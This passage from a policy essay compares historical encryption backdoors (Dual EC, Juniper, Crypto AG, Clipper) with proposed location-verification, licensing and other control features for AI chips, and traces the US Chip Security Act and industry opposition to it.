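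A separate breach in 2026 affected the FBI. Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026), in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*, reported that the bureau detected unusual activity on 17 February and that a source told CNN it involved a system for managing wiretaps and foreign-intelligence warrants. In April the FBI confirmed that it had classified the breach as a "major incident". The system held personal details of people under investigation and records of whom surveillance targets had called or contacted online, but not the content of those communications. According to Thomas (2026), in *FBI Warns Congress*, the intruders got in through an outside vendor, and several news organisations named China as the suspect. CNN could not establish a link with Salt Typhoon. The FBI has not said how much the intruders took, but the breach matches the 1997 warning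 that attackers would target the places where surveillance data accumulates.

### A random-number generator with a hidden key

Built-in access can be a weakness in a random number generator rather than an explicit wiretap function. Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys, and it usually gets them by stretching a small secret number into a long stream. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard for these generators that included Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), which the NSA had designed.

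Dual EC uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. These are points with a form of arithmetic in which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but infeasible to work backwards from the result to the number. The generator holds a secret number s. Write x( ) for the first coordinate of a point. At each step it produces:

output = x(sQ), with 2 of its 32 bytes removed

next secret = x(sP)

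Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can recover sQ from one output by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the missing two bytes. Multiplying by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the first coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret. That person can then predict all later output, which still looks random to anyone who does not know d.

In 2007, two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed mathematically that whoever chose the elliptic curve points in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. In September 2013 the New York Times, using documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the agency had designed the generator to be breakable. NIST withdrew its recommendation of the generator. The public evidence of the NSA's intention still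 rests on that reporting.

Juniper Networks added Dual EC in 2008 to the software of its NetScreen devices, which many organisations used to encrypt traffic between their offices. Juniper chose its own Q and said in 2013 that its customers were safe, partly because the software passed Dual EC's output through a second generator. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered the software and found that the second generator never ran. Its code was in a loop meant to stop when a counter reached 32, but an earlier step had already set the counter to 32. The same 2008 release lengthened a random value that the devices sent unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an eavesdropper enough raw output for the attack.

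The researchers tested this on a real device. They replaced Q with a point for which they knew d, recorded three encrypted connections and decrypted each one from its own traffic.

Someone had already done much the same to Juniper's customers. By August 2012 an intruder had accessed the company's source code and replaced its Q with a different one. Juniper shipped the altered software, whose users included US government agencies, until December 2015, when it announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code". Nobody has publicly established who made the change or how much traffic they read. Juniper's first repair restored its original Q, and it agreed to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

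Discussions of escrow had mostly concerned the theft of keys. Checkoway and colleagues argued that the Juniper case revealed a different danger, in which an attacker changes the lock to fit his own key. They thought this was much easier to hide than adding a new means of access, because the intruder had to change only a few constants. That is plausible, but Juniper also took more than two years to find a password, inserted in the same software, that gave full control of a device. The password was easier to detect in use, though, because an intruder had to log in, while the altered Q allowed silent eavesdropping.

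Clipper would have resisted this attack, since nobody could change the keys in a finished chip. The later key recovery plans relied on ordinary software, which would have been more vulnerable.

### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to governments in more than 120 countries. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company, and they had its machines built so that their analysts could read many customers' messages. Iran became suspicious and jailed a Crypto AG salesman in 1992, but the ownership did not become public until journalists published a joint investigation in February 2020.

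In this case the owners used the access as they intended, against their customers, and a third government later used it too. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, SecurityWeek reported. The service used that knowledge to decrypt foreign communications and did not tell the responsible minister.

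Swiss oversight worked badly for more than 25 years. Ministers in office when the story broke had only learned of the affair in autumn 2019, and defence ministry staff had destroyed files between 2011 and 2014, according to Swissinfo. The Swiss Parliament (2020) also found that the intelligence service's director had not heard about it from his predecessor. He ordered a review in summer 2019, before he knew of the journalists' work, but his service then played down the matter.

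### How much the cases prove

Crypto AG's customers did not know that their machines had a weakness, and Dual EC's users were not told of a key. Clipper's built-in access was public from the first day, so people who objected could refuse to buy it, and most did. The Crypto AG and Dual EC cases are therefore poor evidence of how securely an openly run escrow system would have kept its keys, though they better support the objection to secret ciphers in sealed hardware.

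Openness did not prevent every problem. The 40-bit export limit was public too, and software makers complied by building weak encryption modes into their products. Much of that code remained after the controls ended. In 2015 researchers were still finding that attackers could exploit those modes on websites, according to Abelson and colleagues.

Athens and Salt Typhoon are closer comparisons, but defenders of access can reasonably reply that many countries have run lawful wiretap systems for decades with few known breaches. Calculating a rate of abuse would require knowing how many systems exist, how long they have run and how many breaches went unnoticed. The number of unnoticed breaches could be large. The Athens intruders gave themselves away with a faulty update, Juniper took more than three years to notice the changed constant, and Crypto AG kept its secret for half a century.

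The number of breaches is also an incomplete measure of the harm. One intrusion in Athens exposed a prime minister and much of his cabinet, and a thief who stole a whole escrow database could have read the calls of every user. But wiretaps help solve serious crimes every year. The 1997 group considered only the technical risks and costs, and did not try to weigh that benefit.

Clipper would also have been harder to abuse than the Greek exchanges. An intruder in an exchange would have collected only encrypted speech and would still have needed the escrowed keys, which officers carried by hand. Denning's comparison with unencrypted telephones is strongest here, because calls in Athens were not encrypted inside the exchange. But the government planned to deliver keys electronically, which would have exposed them to network intruders like those in most of these cases.

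## How would control features in AI chips work?

The main proposals for AI chips would let someone check where a chip is, what software it runs or how much computing it has done, or limit what it can do. Unlike key escrow, they do not involve keeping copies of customers' keys. For a chip's owner, the biggest difference is between features that only observe the chip and features that can stop it.

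| Mechanism | What it does | Can it stop the chip? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Proves the chip's identity and software | No | In commercial use |
| Location verification | Shows that the chip is within some distance of a server | No | Tested; Nvidia offers a version |
| Computation reporting | Gives a signed record of the work done | No | Proposed, using some existing parts |
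| Cluster limit | Caps how many chips can work together | Partly | Proposed |
| Operating licence | Makes the chip depend on a renewable permit | Yes | Proposed for AI chips |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Checks each job against a set of rules | Yes | Research design |

### Remote attestation

Most of these features depend on remote attestation, which uses digital signatures. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip and that nobody has altered the message. A check works like this:

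1. The party making the check, the verifier, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of its firmware.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number together and sends them back.
4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the manufacturer has certified the key, and compares the fingerprint with those of approved firmware.

The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old reply as a new one. The reply contains the chip's identity and the fingerprint, but nothing about the customer's data.

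Nvidia builds a digital certificate into each data-centre GPU during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that the secret key is stored on the chip itself, according to Nvidia's public documents. Unlike Clipper's escrow, attestation does not require anyone else to hold a copy of the key, though the owner still has to trust that the manufacturer did not keep one.

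If the check fails, the verifier learns that it should not trust the chip, but the chip keeps running. A customer might then keep sensitive data off that machine. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that Google already checks the chips in its data centres remotely for signs of compromise. Some multiplayer games use similar hardware to prevent cheating.

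### Timing a reply

Attestation shows which chip replied, but not where it is. Satellite positioning would not help much, because the signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and are fairly easy to fake. Ping-based location verification, also known as delay-based verification, times a signed reply instead. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server stops the clock and checks the signature.

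A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives t milliseconds after the request, the signal has gone there and back in that time, so the chip's distance d from the server satisfies:

d ≤ 200 × t / 2

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply after 12 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 200 × 12 / 2 = 1,200 km away. The table compares that limit with approximate straight-line distances.

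| Place | Distance from Kuala Lumpur | Fastest possible reply through fibre | Possible at 12 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 310 km | 3.1 ms | Yes |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 1,010 km | 10.1 ms | Yes |
| Bangkok | 1,190 km | 11.9 ms | Yes |
| Jakarta | 1,190 km | 11.9 ms | Yes |
| Southern Hainan | 1,880 km | 18.8 ms | No |
| Shenzhen | 2,540 km | 25.4 ms | No |
| Beijing | 4,350 km | 43.5 ms | No |

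Hainan is the Chinese province nearest to Kuala Lumpur, so the reply rules out every Chinese province. That holds even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because the limit would then be 1,800 km.

The reply time sets a maximum distance to the chip but gives no direction, so it does not reveal an address or even a country. The chip is probably much closer than the maximum, because cables do not run in straight lines, and routers and signing take time. A chip in the building next door could take 12 milliseconds to reply if its software were slow.

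Using several servers narrows the area. If a server in Singapore received a reply from the same chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip would be within 500 km of Singapore, which rules out Bangkok, Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City. But it would still be hard to tell central Singapore from Johor Bahru, about 25 km away in Malaysia, because the extra distance adds only a quarter of a millisecond to the round trip. The check would also work poorly near the border of a country under export controls. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip had not crossed the border.

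A slow reply proves very little, because network congestion can make a chip look further away than it is, though nothing can make the signal arrive faster than physics allows. A reply after 30 milliseconds would put the chip within 3,000 km of Kuala Lumpur, an area that includes Shenzhen, even if the chip had never left Malaysia. An owner who deliberately delayed replies would get the same result, and AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could treat such a wide range as a warning sign. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* defines verification as obtaining information to determine "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has broken export controls. A fast reply can meet that standard for showing that a chip is not in China, but a slow one can only give investigators a reason to look.

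A timing check requires sending very little data off the chip. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that it would reveal nothing about what the customer was doing, "not even where exactly the chip is". That describes the check alone, but some products that include one collect more data. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool for data centres, also collects each chip's power use, temperature and configuration, and sends the signed data to Nvidia, according to CafeF. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, acknowledges that power use can reveal when a company is training a model.

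Location verification alone cannot disable a chip. Under the proposed Chip Security Act, companies would receive the location data and tell the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to the CAIS Action Fund. Geofencing would add a means of control by deactivating chips in the wrong country, but AI Frontiers reports that making it secure may require more extensive changes to the chip.

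### Tests and costs

Ping-based verification has already been tested on Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service, so a working system might not need its own servers. The article does not give the test's accuracy in locating the chips. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also cites the H100 demonstrations in support of the bill.

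Nvidia demonstrated its own version privately in 2025, as an optional update that estimates a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers (TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*). By the end of November 2026, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Google may have been tracking the location of its own AI chips for longer. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that it does so for security purposes. This suggests the method is practical on a large scale, but it is weak evidence that the method would work against smuggling, because Google owns the chips and has no reason to falsify their location.

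Estimates of the cost of location verification are low but differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer attributes to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The first estimate is presumably based on fewer servers or cheaper rented ones. Even $12.5 million is small compared with the value of the chips. AI Frontiers describes a deal in which smugglers sent about 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia, and at that price $12.5 million would buy about 330 chips.

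The fullest comparison of options is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise explained it in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The study considered five kinds of method:

- physical inspections;
- inspections by mail;
- inspections by video;
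- inventory software;
- automatic geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, pings and inference from the networks a chip connects to.

The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many per dollar as physical inspections.

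That is a strong result, but the scenarios are combinations of assumptions rather than observations of real smugglers. The number of chips smuggled is an important unknown. CNAS estimated 100,000 for 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. Feldgoise also told Tavenner that ping-based checks have "serious limitations". In its summary in *export controls*, CSET therefore recommends combining pings with a small number of physical inspections. Inspectors can follow up on slow replies and visit sites that pings cannot reach.

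### Counting computation

A chip's location does not reveal what its owner is doing with it. Some researchers want chips to produce trustworthy reports of how much computing an AI developer has used, so that a regulator or rival could check the developer's claims without seeing its model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on a workshop of hardware, AI and policy specialists to describe how this might work.

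The report would come from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the owner's other software cannot read or alter. Code inside it would count the operations, sign the total with the chip's key and send it to an auditor, without sending the training data or the model. If the signature failed or the report never came, the auditor would know the claim was unsupported, but the chip would keep working.

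An auditor who wants to know how much computation went into a model has to add up the operations counted by every chip that worked on it, but no chip's own count shows which others took part. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that figure, but 50,000 such chips working together would need about 23 days.

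O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the fast connections between chips so that each chip can identify the ones it is working with. This would also help protect a model from theft. The same feature could limit the size of a cluster by making chips refuse to connect to more than a set number of others. A chip under such a limit could still run small jobs but could not take part in the largest training runs. They present these ideas as research, with many open questions about how to make the feature secure and how to fit it to the different ways companies connect their chips.

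### Permission to run

An operating licence would give someone other than the owner the power to stop a chip. CNAS proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip, which would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a digital licence for a particular chip, valid for a limited time.
2. The security module checks that the licence is genuine and current and that the chip has approved firmware.
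3. If both checks succeed, the chip runs normally.
4. If the licence has expired or the firmware is out of date, the module blocks the chip from operating.

The firmware rule would make owners install security fixes. An issuer could also refuse to renew a licence for other reasons, for example if the chip had failed a location check or its owner had refused a legally required inspection.

The issuer signs each licence and the chip checks the signature, whereas in attestation the chip signs a message for others to check. The most important secret in a licensing scheme is therefore the issuer's key, which is kept outside the chip. Whoever holds that key can decide which chips work, and a thief who stole it could license smuggled chips.

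Very little information needs to leave the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which the chip performs certain operations only if it has a licence. The owner could transfer the licence to the chip as a file, and the issuer would need to know only which chip the licence was for. A system that made renewal depend on location or on the amount of computation would have to collect that information too.

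An expired licence would stop an honest owner's chip as well as a smuggler's. If the renewal server failed, or the company running it closed, chips would stop working when their licences ran out. Longer licences would reduce this risk but would also let diverted chips work for longer. If a licence lasted only a day, refusing to renew it would be almost the same as using a kill switch.

CNAS says that some commercial products already use hardware licences and that current AI chips have several of the necessary parts. The missing part is protection against tampering. In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add it.

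### Flexible guarantees

In 2024, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. It would put a second chip, the guarantee processor, next to the AI accelerator. This processor would check the instructions and data entering and leaving the accelerator against a set of rules. It would block any job that broke a rule, such as a limit on the total computing used for one model. It could also sign a statement that a job had followed the rules, without revealing the model.

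The guarantees are flexible because the rules are software. Governments could agree on new rules years after a company had bought the hardware, and the design could require several parties to approve each change. The device could enforce the rules locally, so a regulator would not necessarily receive any data.

A secure enclosure would surround both chips and disable the device if it detected tampering. The designers wanted to publish the design so that anyone could check it for hidden functions, which the NSA did not allow with Skipjack. Even then, a buyer could not open the enclosure to check a particular device against the published design without triggering the tamper response.

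### Physical access, offline sites and chips already sold

All of these mechanisms are weaker against a determined owner who has the chip in hand. Commercial security features mostly protect an owner against outsiders, whereas export controls would use them to restrict the owner. CNAS found that the commercial versions are not typically built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access. Removing a secret key from a chip would take highly specialised tools, but a government that wanted thousands of chips might be able to afford the tools.

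CNAS distinguishes chips that resist tampering from chips that only show evidence of it. Tamper evidence is easier to provide and may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, but it is of little use in a country that will not admit them. Inspectors would also need a record of who owns each chip, and IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry.

Some data centres are not connected to the internet, often for good security reasons, so a remote server cannot time replies from their chips. The CAIS Action Fund points out that periodic on-site audits, which the Chip Security Act would allow, could cover these sites. An offline licence would also work there, because it does not need a permanent connection.

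Adding controls to chips already sold depends on customers' cooperation. Petrie, who has worked on firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia would need only a firmware update to add location checks, since the hardware is already present. TRT World reported that Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support the two older generations. But customers have to install the update, and smugglers have no reason to. A new requirement could cover future exports and customers who want to stay on good terms with the manufacturer, but it would do little about chips that have already been smuggled. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

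## What would US law require of AI chips, and who opposes it?

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that exporters of AI chips have some reliable way of detecting diversion. Unlike Clipper, which was voluntary, this requirement would be mandatory, although a location check inside the chip would be only one way to comply. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the bill in May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to pass it as part of the annual defence bill.

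Lawmakers have rewritten the Act several times. The most detailed recent version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered on 28 June to add to the House defence bill. Lawmakers circulated revised wording in November, so the final law may differ from this version.

### Chips and methods

The June text covers AI chips that already fall under US export controls, computers that contain them, and anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". It leaves out ordinary central processors, network switches and products not designed or marketed for data centres. The rules would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. They would not apply to chips that stay in the United States, while Clipper was aimed mainly at calls between Americans.

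Commerce could accept any of these methods:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable;
- pings, in which a trusted server times a chip's signed replies, using software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not reached a barred destination.

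The department could require different methods by region and by company. An American cloud company that ran its own data centre in Japan might only have to attest to its inventory, while a little-known reseller elsewhere might have to accept both pings and audits. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, has described it as a rule that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged". The June text is looser, because an exporter could comply without adding anything to the chip.

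Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. A company that knows the inspection date could temporarily bring smuggled chips back or move other evidence away. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the objection does not depend on it. The Commerce Department could fix the problem by ordering surprise visits, which the text allows but does not require.

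No method on the list would show who is using a chip. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in other countries, and a chip in Malaysia would pass a location check no matter who was renting it. Other measures before Congress deal with remote access.

### Deadlines and reports

Commerce would have to start assessing possible methods on the day the Act became law, report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and issue final rules within a year. If the president signed the June text in late December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027.

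The May 2025 bill, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), was stricter and set shorter deadlines than the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Rehman quotes the passages that set the later version's deadlines.

| | May 2025 bill | Committee version, March 2026 | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement begins | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
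| What exporters need | Location verification on every covered chip | A mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip was diverted | The same, in line with Commerce's own recommendations |
| When companies must report | On credible information of diversion or tampering | When the mechanism fails to rule out diversion | The same, if Commerce decides to include the duty |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
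| Further mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The change in the reporting duty was the least noticed and may matter most. If a chip supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur answered a ping so slowly that it could be in Shenzhen, the 2025 bill would not have required the exporter to report it, because a slow reply is not credible information that anyone has moved the chip. Under the committee version, the check would have failed to rule out diversion, so the exporter would have had to explain or fix the failure within a reasonable time or tell the government.

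CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to the bill's critics written before the committee vote, said companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence. That was true of the original bill, but it would be true of the June text only if Commerce left the broader duty out of its rules.

The CAIS Action Fund also states that the Act "does not permit government surveillance". But each of these texts would let Commerce itself verify a chip's ownership and location, and keep a register of where every covered chip is and who uses it. With such a register, the government would hold data in addition to the company-held data that the CAIS Action Fund describes, though the register would not reveal what anyone was computing. Rehman wants to require Commerce to keep the register because it could later help verify an international treaty on AI.

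### Further mechanisms and the kill-switch clause

The Act would also require Commerce to look for stronger controls. The 2025 bill would have had it study ways to check what work a chip was doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could easily include a kill switch. Neither item appears in the June text. Commerce would instead study how to prevent tampering, what each method would cost, how much it would slow the chips and whether it would add new vulnerabilities. It would repeat the study every year for three years after the first.

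The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revision dated 15 July 2025, contains a clause about kill switches that was not in the May 2025 bill. The clause also appears in the June 2026 text. It provides that nothing in the Act may be read as directing the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. Nor may the Act be read as directing the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

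The CAIS Action Fund overstates the Act's protection when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors. The clause limits what the Act orders the Secretary to do, but it does not ban the Secretary from requiring a kill switch, and another line preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law. A future Secretary who wanted a kill switch could not claim that Congress had ordered one, but could argue that the Act left the choice open. The word "backdoor" does not appear in the June text. The protection is still firmer than what Clipper's users had, since the White House refused to put the escrow rules into legislation.

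### From committee to the defence bill

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that a country exporting such chips needed confidence that the chips would not reach the Chinese military, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

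Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House approved its version of that bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026). The same month, Senate leaders planned to add the Act and two other chip bills to the Senate version in a package of amendments, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website. One of the other bills would stop the sale of the most advanced chips to China, and the other would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. The administration had not taken a public position on any of the three bills.

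*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a scandal at Nvidia that revived the effort that autumn. The New York Times reported on 29 October that American intelligence officials regarded Alice Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China, though it says it complies with export law. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill.

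On 3 December the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled his support for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg cited unnamed people who said that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed, and that the three bills had changed little in the talks. Her sources expected the negotiators to release the package within days. At that point the Act was a reported agreement, with no public final text and no vote in either chamber.

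### Nvidia's use of Clipper

In August 2025, days after China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about security risks in its chips, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, published Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He opposed proposals for built-in controls that could disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent, and likened them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He did not name the Chip Security Act. He cited Clipper as his historical example, calling it a "debacle" and a policy and technical failure.

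Reber's post misdescribes the technical failure in an important way. It says researchers had found fundamental flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. Blaze's attack let Clipper's users escape the escrow but did not expose anyone's calls to outsiders. The card's owner would have run Blaze's rogue file-encryption program and stood to gain from it. Frankel and Yung's attack with borrowed LEAFs is closer to Reber's description, since a criminal could use it to incriminate an honest caller, but it did not tamper with the victim's software either.

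Blaze showed that device owners could evade a built-in control. Applied to AI chips, his result is a reason to doubt that location checks will stop smugglers, but it gives honest customers little reason to fear the checks.

Reber's other two claims are better supported. He wrote that escrow created central weaknesses that adversaries could exploit. Abelson and colleagues argued the same in 1997, although nobody is known to have stolen Clipper's keys. He also wrote that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence, and the comments that NIST received in 1993 support him. This evidence does not concern kill switches, because Clipper's escrow could not turn off a telephone.

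The CAIS Action Fund replied that location checks, unlike Clipper, need no new hardware, cannot read data, and would be run openly by companies. The second difference is the strongest, because a timed reply contains nothing about the customer's work. A software check is cheaper and easier to inspect, but the government put Clipper in sealed hardware because owners can change software. Clipper was also less secretive than the Fund suggested, as the White House announced it publicly and classified only the cipher and the details of the LEAF.

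The CAIS Action Fund also cited Reber's concession that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", and argued that ping software fits that description. The software would not quite fit if the Act made it compulsory, since owners could hardly be free to switch off a check meant to catch them.

### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae's Spanish-language account of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia had introduced its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, three months earlier. The company had confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

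Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had been more positive in private. He said that when he raised tracking in technical discussions, the company's representatives answered in effect that of course they could do it, but that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment about his account.

Foster wants the bill to pass and was recalling private conversations, so his account alone would not be conclusive, but it fits what Nvidia was doing at the time. The CAIS Action Fund also quotes the company as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop".

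The two sides partly meant different things by "feasible." Nvidia's engineers could estimate the location of a chip whose owner cooperated. It is harder to know whether the same check would catch an owner trying to defeat it, and trade associations said the technology must be "validated at a global deployment scale" first. The CAIS Action Fund called this a Catch-22, because the associations opposed the deployment that would provide the evidence. The associations' doubts about pings are reasonable, but they are a much weaker objection to the committee's version of the Act, because it also permitted audits, which need no new technology.

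Nvidia also disputed the scale of diversion. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the amount found by the authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024. The two claims do not contradict each other, because Nvidia was counting only cases that had been found.

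### Costs and lobbying

The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, argued that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive. Supporters replied that tracking would let these companies sell more, since the government could allow larger shipments to countries it only partly trusted. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress made this argument in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

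The June text does not guarantee that exchange. Commerce would have to include in its report to Congress any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips with security mechanisms, but it would not have to make any. Clipper's manufacturers faced similar uncertainty in 1993, when the White House said only that it expected to approve some exports. Under the Act, Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security, and left exporters exposed to foreign chips that other export powers could not address. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

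Nobody has published a good estimate of what compliance would cost the chipmakers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) put the government's cost at $12 million up to 2031, mostly for ten more staff at Commerce. It did not count what companies would spend to meet new licence conditions, because federal budget law does not treat such conditions as a mandate on business. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, said the Act could bring Nvidia new compliance costs but gave no figure.

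The best-documented lobbying concerned a different bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. In 2025 Nvidia led a White House-backed effort to remove it from that year's defence bill. At the hearing on 3 December 2026 the Act's author, Senator Banks, told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Huang said he did not know the details of the bill. The news item on Banks' website also reported significant opposition to the Chip Security Act across the tech industry, but added that the lobbying differed from bill to bill. Rehman's assumption that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association produced the Chip Security Act's longer deadlines is plausible, but Rehman offers no evidence for it.

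### Nvidia's own requirement

On 30 November 2026, three days before that hearing, Nvidia announced it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would verify which chips the companies had and where the chips were, for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery and appoint a chief compliance officer, according to CBS News.

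The largest maker of AI chips was now offering tracking to the government as a safeguard, which made it much harder to argue that tracking was infeasible. The offer also went beyond what Reber had defended in 2025, because Fleet Intelligence would no longer be optional for the companies concerned.

Nvidia's policy, however, applies to only some of its customers, and the company can change it at any time. The Act would cover every exporter of the listed chips. It would also require Commerce to judge whether a method could reliably detect diversion, a question Nvidia avoided answering when it introduced the tool.

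### Foster's licensing plan

Under the Act, an exporter that discovered a stolen or smuggled chip could report it but could not stop it working. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 to require licences for operating advanced processors, which would have to verify their licences before connecting. This would go well beyond the location checks that the CAIS Action Fund defends and would resemble the operating licence that CNAS proposed in 2024. Depending on who issued the licences and how long they lasted, the bill could also let someone other than the owner shut a chip down, which Reber's post had warned against.

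## Would foreign buyers accept chips with such controls?

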